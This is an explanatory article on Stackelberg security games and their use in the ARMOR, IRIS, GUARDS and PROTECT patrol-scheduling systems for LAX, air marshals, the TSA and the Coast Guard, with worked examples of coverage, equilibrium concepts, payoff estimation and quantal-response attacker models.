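# Stackelberg security games for airports, ports and coast guard patrols

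## The problem of guarding many targets with few patrols

A Stackelberg security game is a mathematical model of guarding many places with too few guards, against an enemy who can watch the guards before choosing where to strike. Solving the game produces a randomized patrol plan, so the enemy may learn how often each place is guarded but not where the guards will be tomorrow. Computer scientists at the University of Southern California turned the model into scheduling software, which the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using in August 2007. Versions for the Federal Air Marshal Service, the Transportation Security Administration and the Coast Guard followed within four years.

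Police at Los Angeles International Airport (LAX) set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and send bomb-sniffing dogs through the terminals, but they do not have enough of either to be everywhere at once. The airport has eight terminals, which differ in size, in passenger numbers and in whether they serve international or only domestic flights. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes five roads leading in from the city, while a university press release, *USC Engineered Anti-Terrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* (The Maritime Executive, 2013), gives six. In the model, the police are the defender and the terrorist group is the attacker. A target is anything that one side can attack and the other can guard, in this case a terminal or a road. A patrol unit is a dog team or a checkpoint.

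With few patrols, police have to decide which targets to guard first, and surveillance by attackers makes this harder. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues noted in *Security Applications* in 2009 that terrorist organizations observe their targets at length and plan slowly. A patient attacker can find the gaps in any fixed schedule that has them, for example by driving into the airport every morning for weeks and recording which roads have a checkpoint. If the police guard only the biggest terminals, the attacker can choose the next biggest without risk of meeting a canine patrol. If they rotate on a timetable, the attacker can learn when each terminal is unguarded.

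Officers at LAX tried to vary their schedules by hand. They rotated the checkpoints through the inbound roads and made random changes to the cycle. When Jain and colleagues examined the old schedules, they found clear patterns. The most obvious was that no checkpoint ever stood in the same place on two consecutive days. Avoiding repeats may well have felt random to the officers, but with one checkpoint and five roads, a random choice would repeat the previous day's road one day in five, or about 73 times a year. An observer who sees no repeat in two months can be nearly sure that the road with today's checkpoint will have no checkpoint tomorrow.

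Psychologists have known since at least the 1970s that people who try to produce random sequences fall into patterns. This problem affects harbour patrols as well as airports. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012) reports that human schedulers produce predictable times, routes and activities, and that an adversary who observes them can get around them. A person also cannot weigh all the possible schedules. Two dog teams that each work two hours, in any of seven terminals each hour, can be scheduled in 7⁴ = 2,401 ways, and the number grows exponentially with the number of teams and hours.

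A computer that chooses each terminal with equal probability would remove the patterns, but it would also send the dogs to a quiet domestic terminal as often as to the busiest international one. Two terms help describe this drawback. Coverage is the probability that a patrol unit is guarding a given target when the attack comes. A payoff is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for one player, and each target needs four: one per player if it is guarded and one per player if it isn't. In an illustration from Jain and colleagues, the defender gets 5 if the attacker strikes a guarded target and −20 if the target is unguarded, while the attacker gets −10 and 30. At a coverage of one half, the attacker's expected payoff is 10 and the defender's is −7.5. At three quarters, the attacker's expected payoff is zero, which is no better than not attacking.

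In an example with invented numbers, one dog team guards three terminals. A successful attack gains the attacker 6, 3 or 1, depending on the terminal, and the defender loses the same amount. If the attacker runs into a patrol, neither side gains or loses anything. Equal probabilities give each terminal a coverage of one third, so an attacker who knows this attacks the most valuable one and expects to gain 4. If the police instead weight the draw by value, with coverage of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the most the attacker can expect falls to 2.4. But the dogs still spend a tenth of their time at the least valuable terminal, which this attacker would not choose even if it were never guarded. Moving that tenth to the other two terminals, for coverage of two thirds and one third, lowers the most the attacker can expect to 2.

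Weighting by value doesn't account for an attacker who responds to the weights. Accounting for that response can make a large difference. In simulations that Jain and colleagues ran on the airport's own game models, three dog teams on a schedule that did so did better than six scheduled with equal odds. Such a plan, which picks among possible schedules at random with chosen probabilities, is called a mixed strategy, and the defender's task is to find the best one.

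### Why the defender moves first

*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) uses a small abstract game to show that a player can gain by letting the other side see its plan. The leader chooses between a and b, and the follower chooses between c and d. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
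| Leader plays b | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If both players choose simultaneously, the leader plays a, because it gives her one point more than b whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so he plays c, and the leader gets 3. If she instead commits to b and lets the follower see it, he prefers d, which gives him 2 rather than 0, and she gets 4. She does better still by committing to a coin toss between a and b. The follower then expects 0.5 from c and 1 from d, so he plays d, and she averages 4.5. She gains only because her commitment changes his choice, and it can do so only if he sees it and believes it.

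Committing to a single action can also be ruinous, like announcing "rock" in advance in a game of rock, paper, scissors. In a security game, it is equivalent to publishing the patrol timetable. However, Jain and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by the game theorists Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir that the power to commit to a mixed strategy never lowers what the leader gets in equilibrium.

A police force has little choice about going first, because it must guard the airport every day and in public, while the attacker picks the moment. It is less clear how much an attacker learns by watching. An and colleagues call full knowledge of the mixed strategy a reasonable approximation of practice. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, call it a pessimistic assumption, which they make because nobody can ask the attacker. A practical advantage of this assumption is that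 the police need to hide only where the dog teams will be on the day, not how often each terminal gets one.

### Origins of the idea

The Stackelberg model is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which one firm sets its output first and a rival adjusts to it. Game theorists later studied inspection games, in which an inspector with limited means faces someone who wants to break the rules undetected, and applied them to arms control and border patrols. By the 2000s researchers had applied leader-and-follower models to infrastructure protection, missile defence and the fingerprint checks on visitors to the United States. In the fingerprint model, the government chooses how to match prints and a terrorist can try to spoil the image. According to Jain and colleagues, most of the work on security was theoretical and dealt with hypothetical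 cases.

Police departments had their own mathematical methods, such as the 1974 hypercube queueing model, which helped them design beats and divide up patrol time. These methods start from where incidents have happened. They work well enough for burglaries and road accidents, but a defender who relies on the record of past attacks will always lag behind an attacker who studies the patrols.

Using these games in practice also required a way to compute the best strategy to commit to. In 2006 the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed that, for some kinds of game, a computer can find this strategy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. Other cases are much harder, including those where the leader does not know which of several types of follower she faces. The airport police had this problem because their attacker might be a well-funded international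 group or an amateur, and the two would value the terminals differently and do different amounts of damage.

A USC group led by the computer scientist Milind Tambe had been working on algorithms for such problems since about 2005. *ARMOR*, a summary page from CREATE, the university's centre for research on terrorism risk, describes the group's two methods. One is for a defender who knows nothing about the attacker, and looks for patrols that reveal as little information as possible. The other, which the airport used, solves a Stackelberg game and requires some knowledge of the attacker, such as which targets an attacker would value most.

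### The four systems

ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) went into service at LAX in August 2007. The airport police use it in two separate programs, one to place checkpoints on the inbound roads and the other to assign dog teams to terminals. By January 2009, officers at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR had inspected 285,589 vehicles. Perrault and colleagues believe it was the first application of game theory to give a security force day-to-day recommendations.

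In May 2008, the USC group began adapting its software for the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover officers on commercial flights. The service's problem resembles the airport's, with flights as targets and marshals as patrol units, but it is much larger, involving thousands of marshals and tens of thousands of flights a day. The adapted software, IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling), entered a pilot programme on international flights in October 2009, after an internal review by the service.

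GUARDS was the most ambitious of the four systems and has left the least record. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wanted one system that more than 400 airports could use, each with its own layout and threats. Its officers can choose among hundreds of activities, from perimeter patrols to the screening of cargo and employees, and an attacker can pick a method that exploits whichever activity is missing. An early version was being tested at Pittsburgh and Los Angeles in late 2009. In 2011, Pita, Tambe and colleagues reported in *GUARDS* that the TSA had the software, was evaluating it at an unnamed airport, and intended to use it nationwide if the trial succeeded.

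PROTECT began when Coast Guard analysts, looking for a way to randomize harbour patrols, found ARMOR in a literature review. According to Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*, an account from the Coast Guard's side, the team considered every port in the country and chose Boston for its simple, confined geography and its mix of critical infrastructure. They divided the harbour into nine patrol areas. The software then produced a 60-day schedule that gave boat crews the start time of each patrol, the areas to visit in order, and whether to query, observe or just pass through in each. The trial started on April 4, 2011, according to USC's Viterbi engineering school.

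Accounts differ on where PROTECT went after Boston, partly because they differ on what counts as use. Defense Media Network reports that the research moved to New York in February 2012, and An and colleagues describe the system there as under test later that year. In August 2012 the U.S. Coast Guard listed New York and Los Angeles/Long Beach as places of "further expansion and testing". The university's press release is more definite, saying that New York followed Boston in early 2012 and that PROTECT was deployed at Los Angeles and Long Beach on February 1, 2013. Kraus, who worked with the USC group, names Boston, New York, Los Angeles "and other ports" in *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016). Perrault and colleagues write of ferry protection in New York, Boston and Houston, but none of the earlier accounts mentions Houston. Boston is the only port on which all the accounts agree, and New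 York had at least a trial. The Coast Guard is responsible for 361 ports, and in early 2013 its programme manager still spoke of a national rollout as a hope.

### What is still in use

The latest statement on ARMOR and IRIS comes from their developers. Perrault and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the LAX police had used ARMOR for ten years, which would take it to about 2017, and that IRIS was "still in deployment today". They do not say what the airport police used afterwards. Their list of public-safety projects omits GUARDS, which Kraus had already described in 2016 as a system that the TSA "earlier tested". Her wording suggests that the national programme never came about, though she does not say so.

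Web searches turn up no later statements from the agencies about IRIS or PROTECT. A U.S. Coast Guard page that was still online in June 2026 says Station Boston "continues using PROTECT", but the text dates from August 2012, so it does not show whether the station still uses the software. Air marshals still fly, and GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2024), testimony to Congress from the federal audit office, describes the service as deploying them on selected flights, but whether IRIS still selects those flights is not public. The lack of news is weak evidence either way, since the service would not disclose details even of the review that led it to adopt IRIS.

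## How a security game is set up and solved

To set up a security game, an analyst needs a list of targets, the number of patrol units and four payoffs for each target. Analysts estimate the payoffs using methods described in the next section. The defender's problem is then to choose one number for each target, its coverage.

### Payoffs and coverage

Each player has one payoff for a guarded target and one for an unguarded target. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) requires that guarding any target make the defender better off and the attacker worse off. One player's gain doesn't have to equal the other's loss, but if it always does, the game is zero-sum.

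The list of coverages, one per target, is the coverage vector. Each player's expected payoff from an attack on a given target is a weighted average:

expected payoff = coverage × payoff if guarded + (1 − coverage) × payoff if unguarded

The targets' coverage probabilities cannot add up to more than the number of patrol units, so one dog team can cover two terminals with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, but not 0.7 and 0.5. In *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) prove that if any unit can guard any target, the defender can achieve any set of coverage probabilities within this limit by choosing randomly among assignments of units to targets.

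The formula assumes that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether it is guarded at that moment. The police's payoff from a bomb in terminal 1 is therefore the same whether the dogs were in terminal 2 or terminal 3. This assumption makes the problem much smaller. Ten units can guard 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways, but the defender only has to choose 100 coverage probabilities, one per target.

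Xu's basic model also assumes that a guard always stops an attack. PROTECT, the Coast Guard's system, instead gives each patrol activity a probability of being effective. In an example from An and colleagues, a boat crew's activity works half the time, and the defender's payoff is 150 if it stops an attack and −50 if it fails. If the attacker strikes the patrolled target, the defender's expected payoff is therefore 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × (−50) = 50. The attacker may also choose not to attack, which Xu represents with a dummy target.

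### The strong Stackelberg equilibrium

The standard solution of a security game is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. It consists of a mixed strategy for the defender and a rule that gives the attacker's response to every mixed strategy she might choose. The attacker picks a target with the highest expected payoff for him and breaks ties in the defender's favor. The defender knows this rule and chooses the mixed strategy that maximizes her own expected payoff.

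The leader's payoff can depend heavily on how the follower breaks ties, as the small leader-and-follower game from the PROTECT article shows. The leader gets 3 without commitment and 4.5 by committing to a coin toss between a and b, but she can do better by playing a more often. Suppose she plays a with probability p. The follower then expects p from c and 2(1 − p) from d, so he prefers d as long as p is below two thirds. Her own payoff when he plays d is 4 + p, so she wants p as high as possible. At exactly two thirds, he is indifferent between c and d. She averages 4.67 if he plays d, but only 2.67 if he plays c, which is less than she gets without commitment.

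The strong equilibrium assumes that he plays d. The weak equilibrium assumes the opposite, and under that assumption the game has no solution. The leader's payoff rises as p increases toward two thirds but falls sharply when p reaches it, so no value of p is best. A strong equilibrium exists in every Stackelberg game, which is one reason Jain and colleagues give for using it in ARMOR and IRIS.

Ties of this kind are normal in security games. If one target were more attractive to the attacker than all the others, the defender could usually gain by moving coverage to it until a second target became equally attractive. Kiekintveld and colleagues call the targets that tie for the attacker's highest expected payoff the "attack set".

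### An example with four targets

Suppose that one patrol unit protects four targets. The attacker gains 10, 6, 4 or 2 if he strikes an unguarded target, depending on the target. If the patrol catches him at any of them, he loses 5 compared with not attacking. The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever he gains and gains 5 when she catches him.

If the patrol divides its time equally, each target is covered 25% of the time. The attacker strikes target 1, where his expected payoff is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 5 = 6.25.

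A defender can find a better plan by starting with no coverage and adding it where the attacker most wants to strike. Each percentage point of coverage at target 1 lowers his expected payoff by 0.15, because a guard turns his gain of 10 into a loss of 5. At 27 percent coverage, target 1 is worth 6 to him, the same as an unguarded target 2. Adding more coverage to target 1 alone would only send him to target 2, so the coverage of both now has to rise together. When coverage reaches 40 percent at target 1 and 18 percent at target 2, both are worth 4 to him, the same as an unguarded target 3.

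The patrol has now used 58 percent of its time. Lowering the attacker's expected payoff at all three targets to 2, where target 4 would become equally attractive, would take coverages of 53, 36 and 22 percent. These add up to 112 percent, more than one patrol unit can provide. The defender therefore divides the remaining 42 percent among the first three targets so that they stay equally attractive, and leaves target 4 unguarded.

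| Target | Attacker's gain if unguarded | His expected payoff at equal coverage | Best coverage | His expected payoff at best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.25 | 0.50 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.25 | 0.32 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.75 | 0.17 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.00 |

The same answer follows from a formula. To bring the attacker's expected payoff at a target down to some level x, the defender needs

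coverage = (gain if unguarded − x) ÷ (gain if unguarded + loss when caught)

Setting the sum of the first three coverages to 1 gives x = 2.44, whereas coverage proportional to the targets' values would leave the attacker with 3.18.

The attacker's expected payoff depends heavily on his loss when caught. If he lost nothing when caught, the best patrol plan would still leave him with an expected payoff of 3.87. Setting x to zero in the formula gives the coverages needed to deter him completely, which are 67, 55, 44 and 29 percent. These total 1.94 patrol units, so deterring him takes two units rather than one.

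### The general procedure

Kiekintveld and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called ORIGAMI, short for Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference. It sorts the targets by what the attacker gets if they are unguarded, from highest to lowest. It then adds them to the attack set one at a time, each time calculating the coverage that would make all the targets in the set equally attractive. When that would take more patrol units than the defender has, or there are no more targets to add, it divides the remaining units in the proportions that keep the targets in the set equally attractive.

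The algorithm also stops if a target reaches full coverage. Suppose the attacker in the example gained 7 at target 1 even with a patrol present, perhaps because his bomb would go off before the dogs could find it. Guarding target 1 could not reduce his gain there below 7, and the other three targets are worth at most 6 to him. The patrol should then stay at target 1 all the time.

Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that the resulting coverage is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium strategy. Their proof starts from the point that extra coverage outside the attack set achieves nothing, because the attacker was not going to strike there. Enlarging the attack set can't hurt the defender, since the attacker breaks ties in her favour. They also note that binary search could find the largest possible attack set faster, and *Designing the Game to Play* (2018) gives a version that uses it.

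ORIGAMI requires that guarding a target helps the defender, but it doesn't otherwise use her payoffs. If her loss from a successful attack on target 2 were 20 instead of 6, and the attacker's payoffs stayed the same, the game would no longer be zero-sum, but the recommended coverages would still be 0.50, 0.32, 0.17 and 0. They would stay the same even though target 2 would be by far the worst place for her to suffer an attack, because under the model's assumptions the attacker, being indifferent, already strikes somewhere else.

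In games of this type, a mistake about what the attacker wants can send patrols to the wrong places, but a mistake about the defender's own losses changes only the forecast of how well she will do. This result assumes that every unit is free to guard any single target. If patrols have to follow routes or tours, the defender's payoffs can affect the best schedule, and finding it requires different algorithms.

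### When the attacker cannot watch

A Stackelberg game assumes that the attacker knows the defender's mixed strategy, but he may know little about it. Xu notes that many attackers do little surveillance and that some defences, such as plainclothes police, are hard to observe. If neither side sees the other's strategy in advance, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. A defender who is unsure what the attacker can see seems to need two plans, one for each case.

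In many security games, every strong Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) prove in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that this holds if a patrol unit that can guard a group of targets on one schedule can also guard any subset of that group. The airport's dog teams meet this condition trivially, because each guards one terminal at a time. According to Korzhyk and colleagues, harbour patrols meet it too.

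The proof first shows that when the condition holds, a strong Stackelberg strategy always minimizes the attacker's best expected payoff. It then uses a zero-sum game with the same attacker payoffs and shows that the defender's Nash strategies are the same in both games. In a zero-sum game, a defender's strategy is a Nash strategy exactly when it minimizes the attacker's best expected payoff.

In the four-target example, an attacker who cannot see the patrols would also have to randomize. In equilibrium he attacks targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 25, 34 and 41 percent. He attacks the least valuable of the three most often because otherwise the defender would do better to concentrate on the more valuable ones. Her best reply is still to cover the three targets with probabilities of 0.50, 0.32 and 0.17. A security game can have several Nash equilibria, but Korzhyk and colleagues show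 that any of the defender's equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's, so she cannot pick the wrong one.

The theorem is about which patrols to run, and the defender's expected payoff can still depend on whether the attacker sees them. In the version where her payoff for losing target 2 is −20, her expected payoff is −2.44 in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. If the attacker moves without seeing the patrols, he attacks target 2 about 18 percent of the time in equilibrium, and the same patrols give her about −4.2. He would also need to know her payoffs to work out his part of the Nash equilibrium, whereas in the Stackelberg game he only has to observe her strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues consider the Nash requirement much harder to justify in practice.

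Air marshals do not meet the condition, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. In principle he could protect only one of the two flights by travelling as an ordinary passenger on the other. But he would have to let a hijacking on that other flight go ahead, and the attacker would have to believe he would not intervene.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. One unit guards either targets A and B together or targets C and D together. The attacker gets 5 at A if it is unguarded and 2 if it is guarded. He gets 4 or 3 at B, and never more than 1 at C or D. The defender gets 9 or 10 if he attacks A but −3 or −2 if he attacks B, so she wants him to choose A. If she guards A and B half the time, each is worth 3.5 to him, he chooses A in the tie, and she expects 9.5. To keep A attractive enough for him to choose it, she has the unit spend the other half of its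 time at C and D, which he would never attack.

This plan works only if he can see it. If he can't, she has no reason ever to leave A and B unguarded, and he can work that out. He then strikes B, and she gets −2. In experiments with games that do not meet the condition, Korzhyk and colleagues found that such conflicts were extremely rare, though they became fairly common once the attacker could strike several targets at once. The proof's failure for air marshals is still a concern, because they work undercover and are harder to observe than dog teams or patrol boats.

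### Does the attacker break ties in the defender's favour?

In a strong equilibrium, a terrorist who is indifferent between targets chooses the one that is best for the defender, which is an odd thing to assume. In the version of the four-target example where the defender's payoff for losing target 2 is −20, the attacker is indifferent between the first three targets. The defender's expected payoff is −2.44 if the attacker strikes target 1 or 3 but −11.9 if he strikes target 2, and the strong equilibrium payoff is −2.44.

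The usual defence of this assumption is that the defender can give the attacker a reason to choose the target she prefers, with almost no loss to herself. If she takes one percentage point of coverage away from target 3 and splits it between targets 1 and 2, the attacker expects 2.53 at target 3 and less than 2.4 at the others, so he strictly prefers target 3. She then expects −2.53, which is 0.09 worse than before, and a smaller shift would make the loss even smaller. On this view, as Korzhyk and colleagues put it, the tie-breaking rule only makes the optimal solution well defined. The rule remains standard in security games, as *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker–Defender Attrition Game* (2025) notes.

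*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) offers a different defence, which is that a single indifferent follower loses nothing by favouring the leader, so it could be reasonable to assume that he will. That assumption might hold for a supplier or a subsidiary, but it is hard to see why it would hold for someone planning an attack.

The argument from small shifts is much better, but it doesn't work in every game. Suppose a marshal can guard two flights only as a pair, and the attacker values them equally but the defender doesn't. Both flights always have the same coverage, so the attacker is indifferent between them, and no change to the schedule will break the tie. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) points out that researchers had routinely applied the argument to games with scheduling constraints without systematically studying whether it held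 there.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen raise a more general objection in *Pure or Unstable* (June 2026). They call a strong Stackelberg equilibrium unstable if the follower has another response that is equally good for him but worse for the leader. They fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random from any continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader then has a single best commitment, which is either pure, with no randomizing, or mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, pure commitments are stable and mixed ones are unstable, again with probability one.

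The leader-and-follower game from the PROTECT article illustrates the reason. The leader gains by raising p until the follower is about to change his response, so her best mixed strategy is exactly where he is indifferent between his two responses. Her own payoffs from those responses, 4.67 and 2.67 in that game, could be equal only by coincidence, which has zero probability when payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Bulinski and colleagues also show that the difference is seldom negligible. When the leader's payoffs are drawn from a wide range, the probability that her best strategy is mixed and the difference is small shrinks in proportion as the range widens.

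Two things limit how this result applies to patrols. First, the paper notes that zero-sum games are always stable. In the original four-target example, the defender expects −2.44 whichever of the three tied targets the attacker picks. Second, the theorem assumes that each combination of actions has its own freely drawn payoff, but payoffs in a security game repeat across combinations. With four targets and one patrol unit, there are 16 combinations but only eight different defender payoffs, two for each target. Random draws would almost never produce that structure, so the theorem doesn't directly cover such games.

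The conclusion still holds for most security games that are not zero-sum. When any unit can guard any target, the attacker's payoffs alone determine the coverages. If the defender's payoffs are unrelated to his, she will almost never be equally well off at two targets that are tied for him. According to An and colleagues, the models behind ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS are not zero-sum, while PROTECT started from a zero-sum game for simplicity. The objection therefore applies more to the earlier systems than to PROTECT's harbour patrols.

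Bulinski and colleagues accept an earlier result by von Stengel and Zamir that, for almost all payoffs, a leader can use a small shift to get as close as she likes to the strong equilibrium payoff, even if the follower breaks ties against her. But they worry about a leader who stays too close to the tie, because a follower who makes a small mistake, or who is willing to accept a slightly lower payoff, can then do her great harm. The one-point shift in the four-target example has this weakness. An attacker who underestimates the coverage of target 2 by 1.4 percentage points will strike there after all, and the defender's expected payoff drops from −2.53 to −11.8.

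The defender can choose a wider margin. With coverages of 0.48, 0.38 and 0.14, target 2 is worth one point less to the attacker than targets 1 and 3, so he would have to underestimate its coverage by nine percentage points before he preferred it. This lowers her expected payoff from −2.44 to −2.78, which seems a small sacrifice to avoid a loss of nearly 12. But how wide the margin should be depends on how accurately attackers observe patrols and how often they choose a target that isn't their best, and she can't determine either from the equilibrium itself.

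## Estimating target values and attacker behaviour

The best coverage in a security game depends on what each target is worth to the attacker and how he chooses among targets, neither of which the defender can observe. Pita, Jain and colleagues write in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* that ARMOR, the airport's system, makes the best use of a fixed number of patrols only "assuming the rewards are accurately modeled". The deployed systems obtained their payoffs in different ways, and PROTECT, the Coast Guard's system, also changed the rule for how the attacker chooses.

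### Where the payoffs come from

For LAX, security experts supplied formulas that convert airport conditions into payoffs. Jain and colleagues list passenger loads, the cost of the infrastructure and the publicity an attacker would gain among the inputs, but the formulas themselves are confidential. For checkpoints, the payoffs also reflect the damage an attacker could do by using a particular road and the chance that officers would catch him there, which falls as traffic gets heavier. ARMOR sets up a separate game for every time slot of every day, so the same terminal can be worth more at a busy hour than at a quiet one. If police learn that an attack on a target is likely, they can raise its value, and the software will assign more patrols there.

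The police cannot know what kind of attacker they face, so ARMOR uses a Bayesian game, in which the defender assigns a probability to each of several attacker types, each with its own payoffs. In Jain and colleagues' example, the police think there is a 20 percent chance that they face a well-financed, hard-core group and an 80 percent chance that they face an amateur. Both types see the same patrols, and each picks the target that suits it best. The police look for the mixed strategy with the best average result, weighting the group's attack at 20 percent and the amateur's at 80 percent.

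Suppose that under some patrol plan the police would lose 10 on average from the group's best attack and 1 from the amateur's. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. The group accounts for 2 of this, so it would have more influence on the patrols even though it is the less likely attacker.

The airport police asked for at least four attacker types. The number in use was secret, so Pita and colleagues ran their published tests with two. The recommended odds for placing two checkpoints stayed the same as they varied the probability of each type between 0.1 and 0.9, and changed only when one type was almost certain. This is reassuring, because nobody has good data on the mix of terrorists, smugglers and petty criminals who might drive into an airport. But the test did not vary the payoffs of each type.

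The air marshals had too many flights for anyone to enter the payoffs one at a time. In a restricted test on real data, there were 2,571 valid flights in a week, and four payoffs for each would have meant 10,284 entries. Officers using IRIS, the air marshals' system, instead score attributes of flights, and IRIS combines the scores into a value for each flight. The Federal Air Marshal Service does not disclose the attributes it uses, but Jain and colleagues suggest some that might matter, such as the number of passengers, the countries served and whether the route crosses densely populated areas. Scoring by attribute reduced the test to 114 entries, and that number stays the same however many flights there are. Officers can still change the value of a single flight, though they rarely need to. However, a wrong score affects every flight that shares the attribute.

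For Boston harbour, a contracted company of risk analysts assigned values to the targets, based on factors such as economic damage, injuries and deaths. The Coast Guard used the length of each patrol activity to estimate how likely it was to stop an attack. An and colleagues modelled PROTECT as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Earlier systems did not use this assumption, partly because a terrorist might welcome the publicity even from a failed attack. The assumption avoided the need to ask experts for a second set of values for the attacker, and the Coast Guard planned to relax it later.

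### What happens when the values are wrong

IRIS bases its scoring on a standard method that estimates terrorism risk from threat (how likely an attack is), vulnerability (how likely it is to succeed) and consequence (how much harm it would do). The National Research Council, which advised the U.S. government on science, criticized the Department of Homeland Security's use of such methods in two reports. In 2008 it objected that the department's bioterrorism assessment had experts assign probabilities to terrorists' decisions as if these were chance events, although terrorists choose their actions in response to the defences they face. In 2010 it concluded that none of the department's risk analysis methods, except those for natural disasters, was yet adequate to support decisions, because their validity and reliability were untested.

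Barry Ezell and four co-authors answered the 2008 criticism of the bioterrorism assessment in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2010. They defended probability estimates as one tool among several, arguing that terrorism risk analysis was so new that no single method was likely to be enough. A security game partly meets the 2008 criticism, because it calculates the probability of an attack on each target from the attacker's response to the patrols. It does not resolve the 2010 concern about relying on a single method, because the values of the targets are still expert judgements and there are too few attacks on airports and harbours to test them against.

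The four-target example shows how much a wrong target value can hurt the defender. Suppose the analysts value target 4 at 2, but if an attack there succeeded, the attacker would gain 6 and the defender would lose 6. The plan leaves target 4 unguarded, so the attacker strikes there and the defender loses 6 instead of the 2.44 she expected. With the right value, she could have held her expected loss to 3.34.

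The defender loses less if the analysts overvalue target 4 than if they undervalue it. If they value it at 6 when it is worth 2, the patrol spends 24 percent of its time there, and the attacker's expected payoff at the other three targets rises from 2.44 to 3.34. The defender therefore loses 0.90, compared with 2.66 when the target is undervalued. The loss is smaller because the wasted coverage weakens protection of the other targets only a little, whereas an attacker seeks out an undervalued target.

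Misjudging only the attacker's values does no harm in this example. If target 4 is worth 6 to the attacker but the defender would lose only 2 there, he still strikes it, and she is slightly better off than she expected. A zero-sum plan that uses her true losses guarantees her a minimum expected payoff, whatever the attacker wants. The ARMOR and IRIS plans have no such guarantee because they are tailored to a separate estimate of the attacker's payoffs.

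Robust versions of the game replace some single estimates with ranges, and the defender plans for the worst case within them. Suppose analysts can say only that target 4 is worth between 2 and 6. If the defender plans for 6, her expected loss cannot exceed 3.34 for any true value in that range. If the true value is 2, however, her expected loss is 0.90 higher than if she had planned for 2. The guarantee does not apply if the true value is outside the range.

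### Attackers who make mistakes

ARMOR, IRIS and GUARDS assume a perfectly rational attacker, who always strikes the target with the highest expected payoff, however small its lead over the next one. Quantal response assumes that he usually picks better targets but sometimes errs, and that costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. The probability that he attacks a given target is

probability of attack = e^(λ × expected payoff of that target) ÷ sum of e^(λ × expected payoff) over all targets

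The parameter λ measures how closely the attacker's choices follow the payoffs. At λ = 0 he picks a target at random, and as λ grows his choices approach perfect rationality.

In the four-target example, the best coverage makes the first three targets worth 2.44 each to the attacker, while the unguarded fourth is worth 2. At λ = 1.5, each of the first three has a weight of e^(1.5 × 2.44), or about 39, and the fourth has a weight of e^3, or about 20. Dividing each weight by the total gives him a 28 percent chance of attacking each of the first three and a 15 percent chance of attacking the fourth, which a perfectly rational attacker would never choose.

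| λ | Chance of attack on target 1 at equal coverage | Chance of attack on each of targets 1–3 at best coverage | Chance of attack on target 4 at best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 26% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 99% | 28% | 15% |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 32% | 5% |

An attacker with λ = 1.5 responds strongly to differences in value between targets. If the patrol divides its time equally, target 1 is worth 3 more to him than the next best target, and he almost always chooses it. His choices look random only when the defender has made the targets nearly equal in value to him, as a good plan does.

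The meaning of λ depends on the scale of the payoffs. If an analyst multiplied every payoff by ten and kept λ at 1.5, the formula would describe an almost perfectly rational attacker. PROTECT's value of λ suits the example because the attacker's payoffs run from −5 to 10 in both games.

### Experiments with human players

The evidence for quantal response in security games came from experiments in which people played the attacker. The USC group published a first comparison in 2011, which Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues extended in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013). They built an online game called "The Guards and The Treasure", modelled on the eight terminals at LAX, and recruited paid players through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

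Each player saw eight gates and knew that guards stood behind three of them, but not which three. For every gate, the screen showed the probability that it was guarded, the reward for opening it if it was unguarded and the penalty if it was guarded. The player opened one gate and was paid according to the result. In one of the games, gate 1 had a guard 59 percent of the time, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so its expected payoff was 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3 = 1.51.

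The researchers used several models of the attacker to compute the guards' probabilities, then compared how well the resulting plans did for the defender. They chose payoffs for which the models would make clearly different predictions. One plan came from DOBSS, the algorithm that ARMOR used, and was based on a perfectly rational attacker. Another, called maximin, maximized the defender's worst possible result.

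The benchmark was COBRA, which James Pita and others in the USC group published in 2009 after running their own experiments with human players. As far as Yang and colleagues knew, it had performed better against people than any other method for security games. COBRA allows for two human weaknesses. One is anchoring, a tendency to start by assuming that all targets are equally well guarded and to adjust too little when the evidence shows otherwise. The other is limited ability to calculate, which can lead an attacker to choose a target slightly worse than the best one. COBRA therefore protects against the attacker choosing whichever near-best target is worst for the defender.

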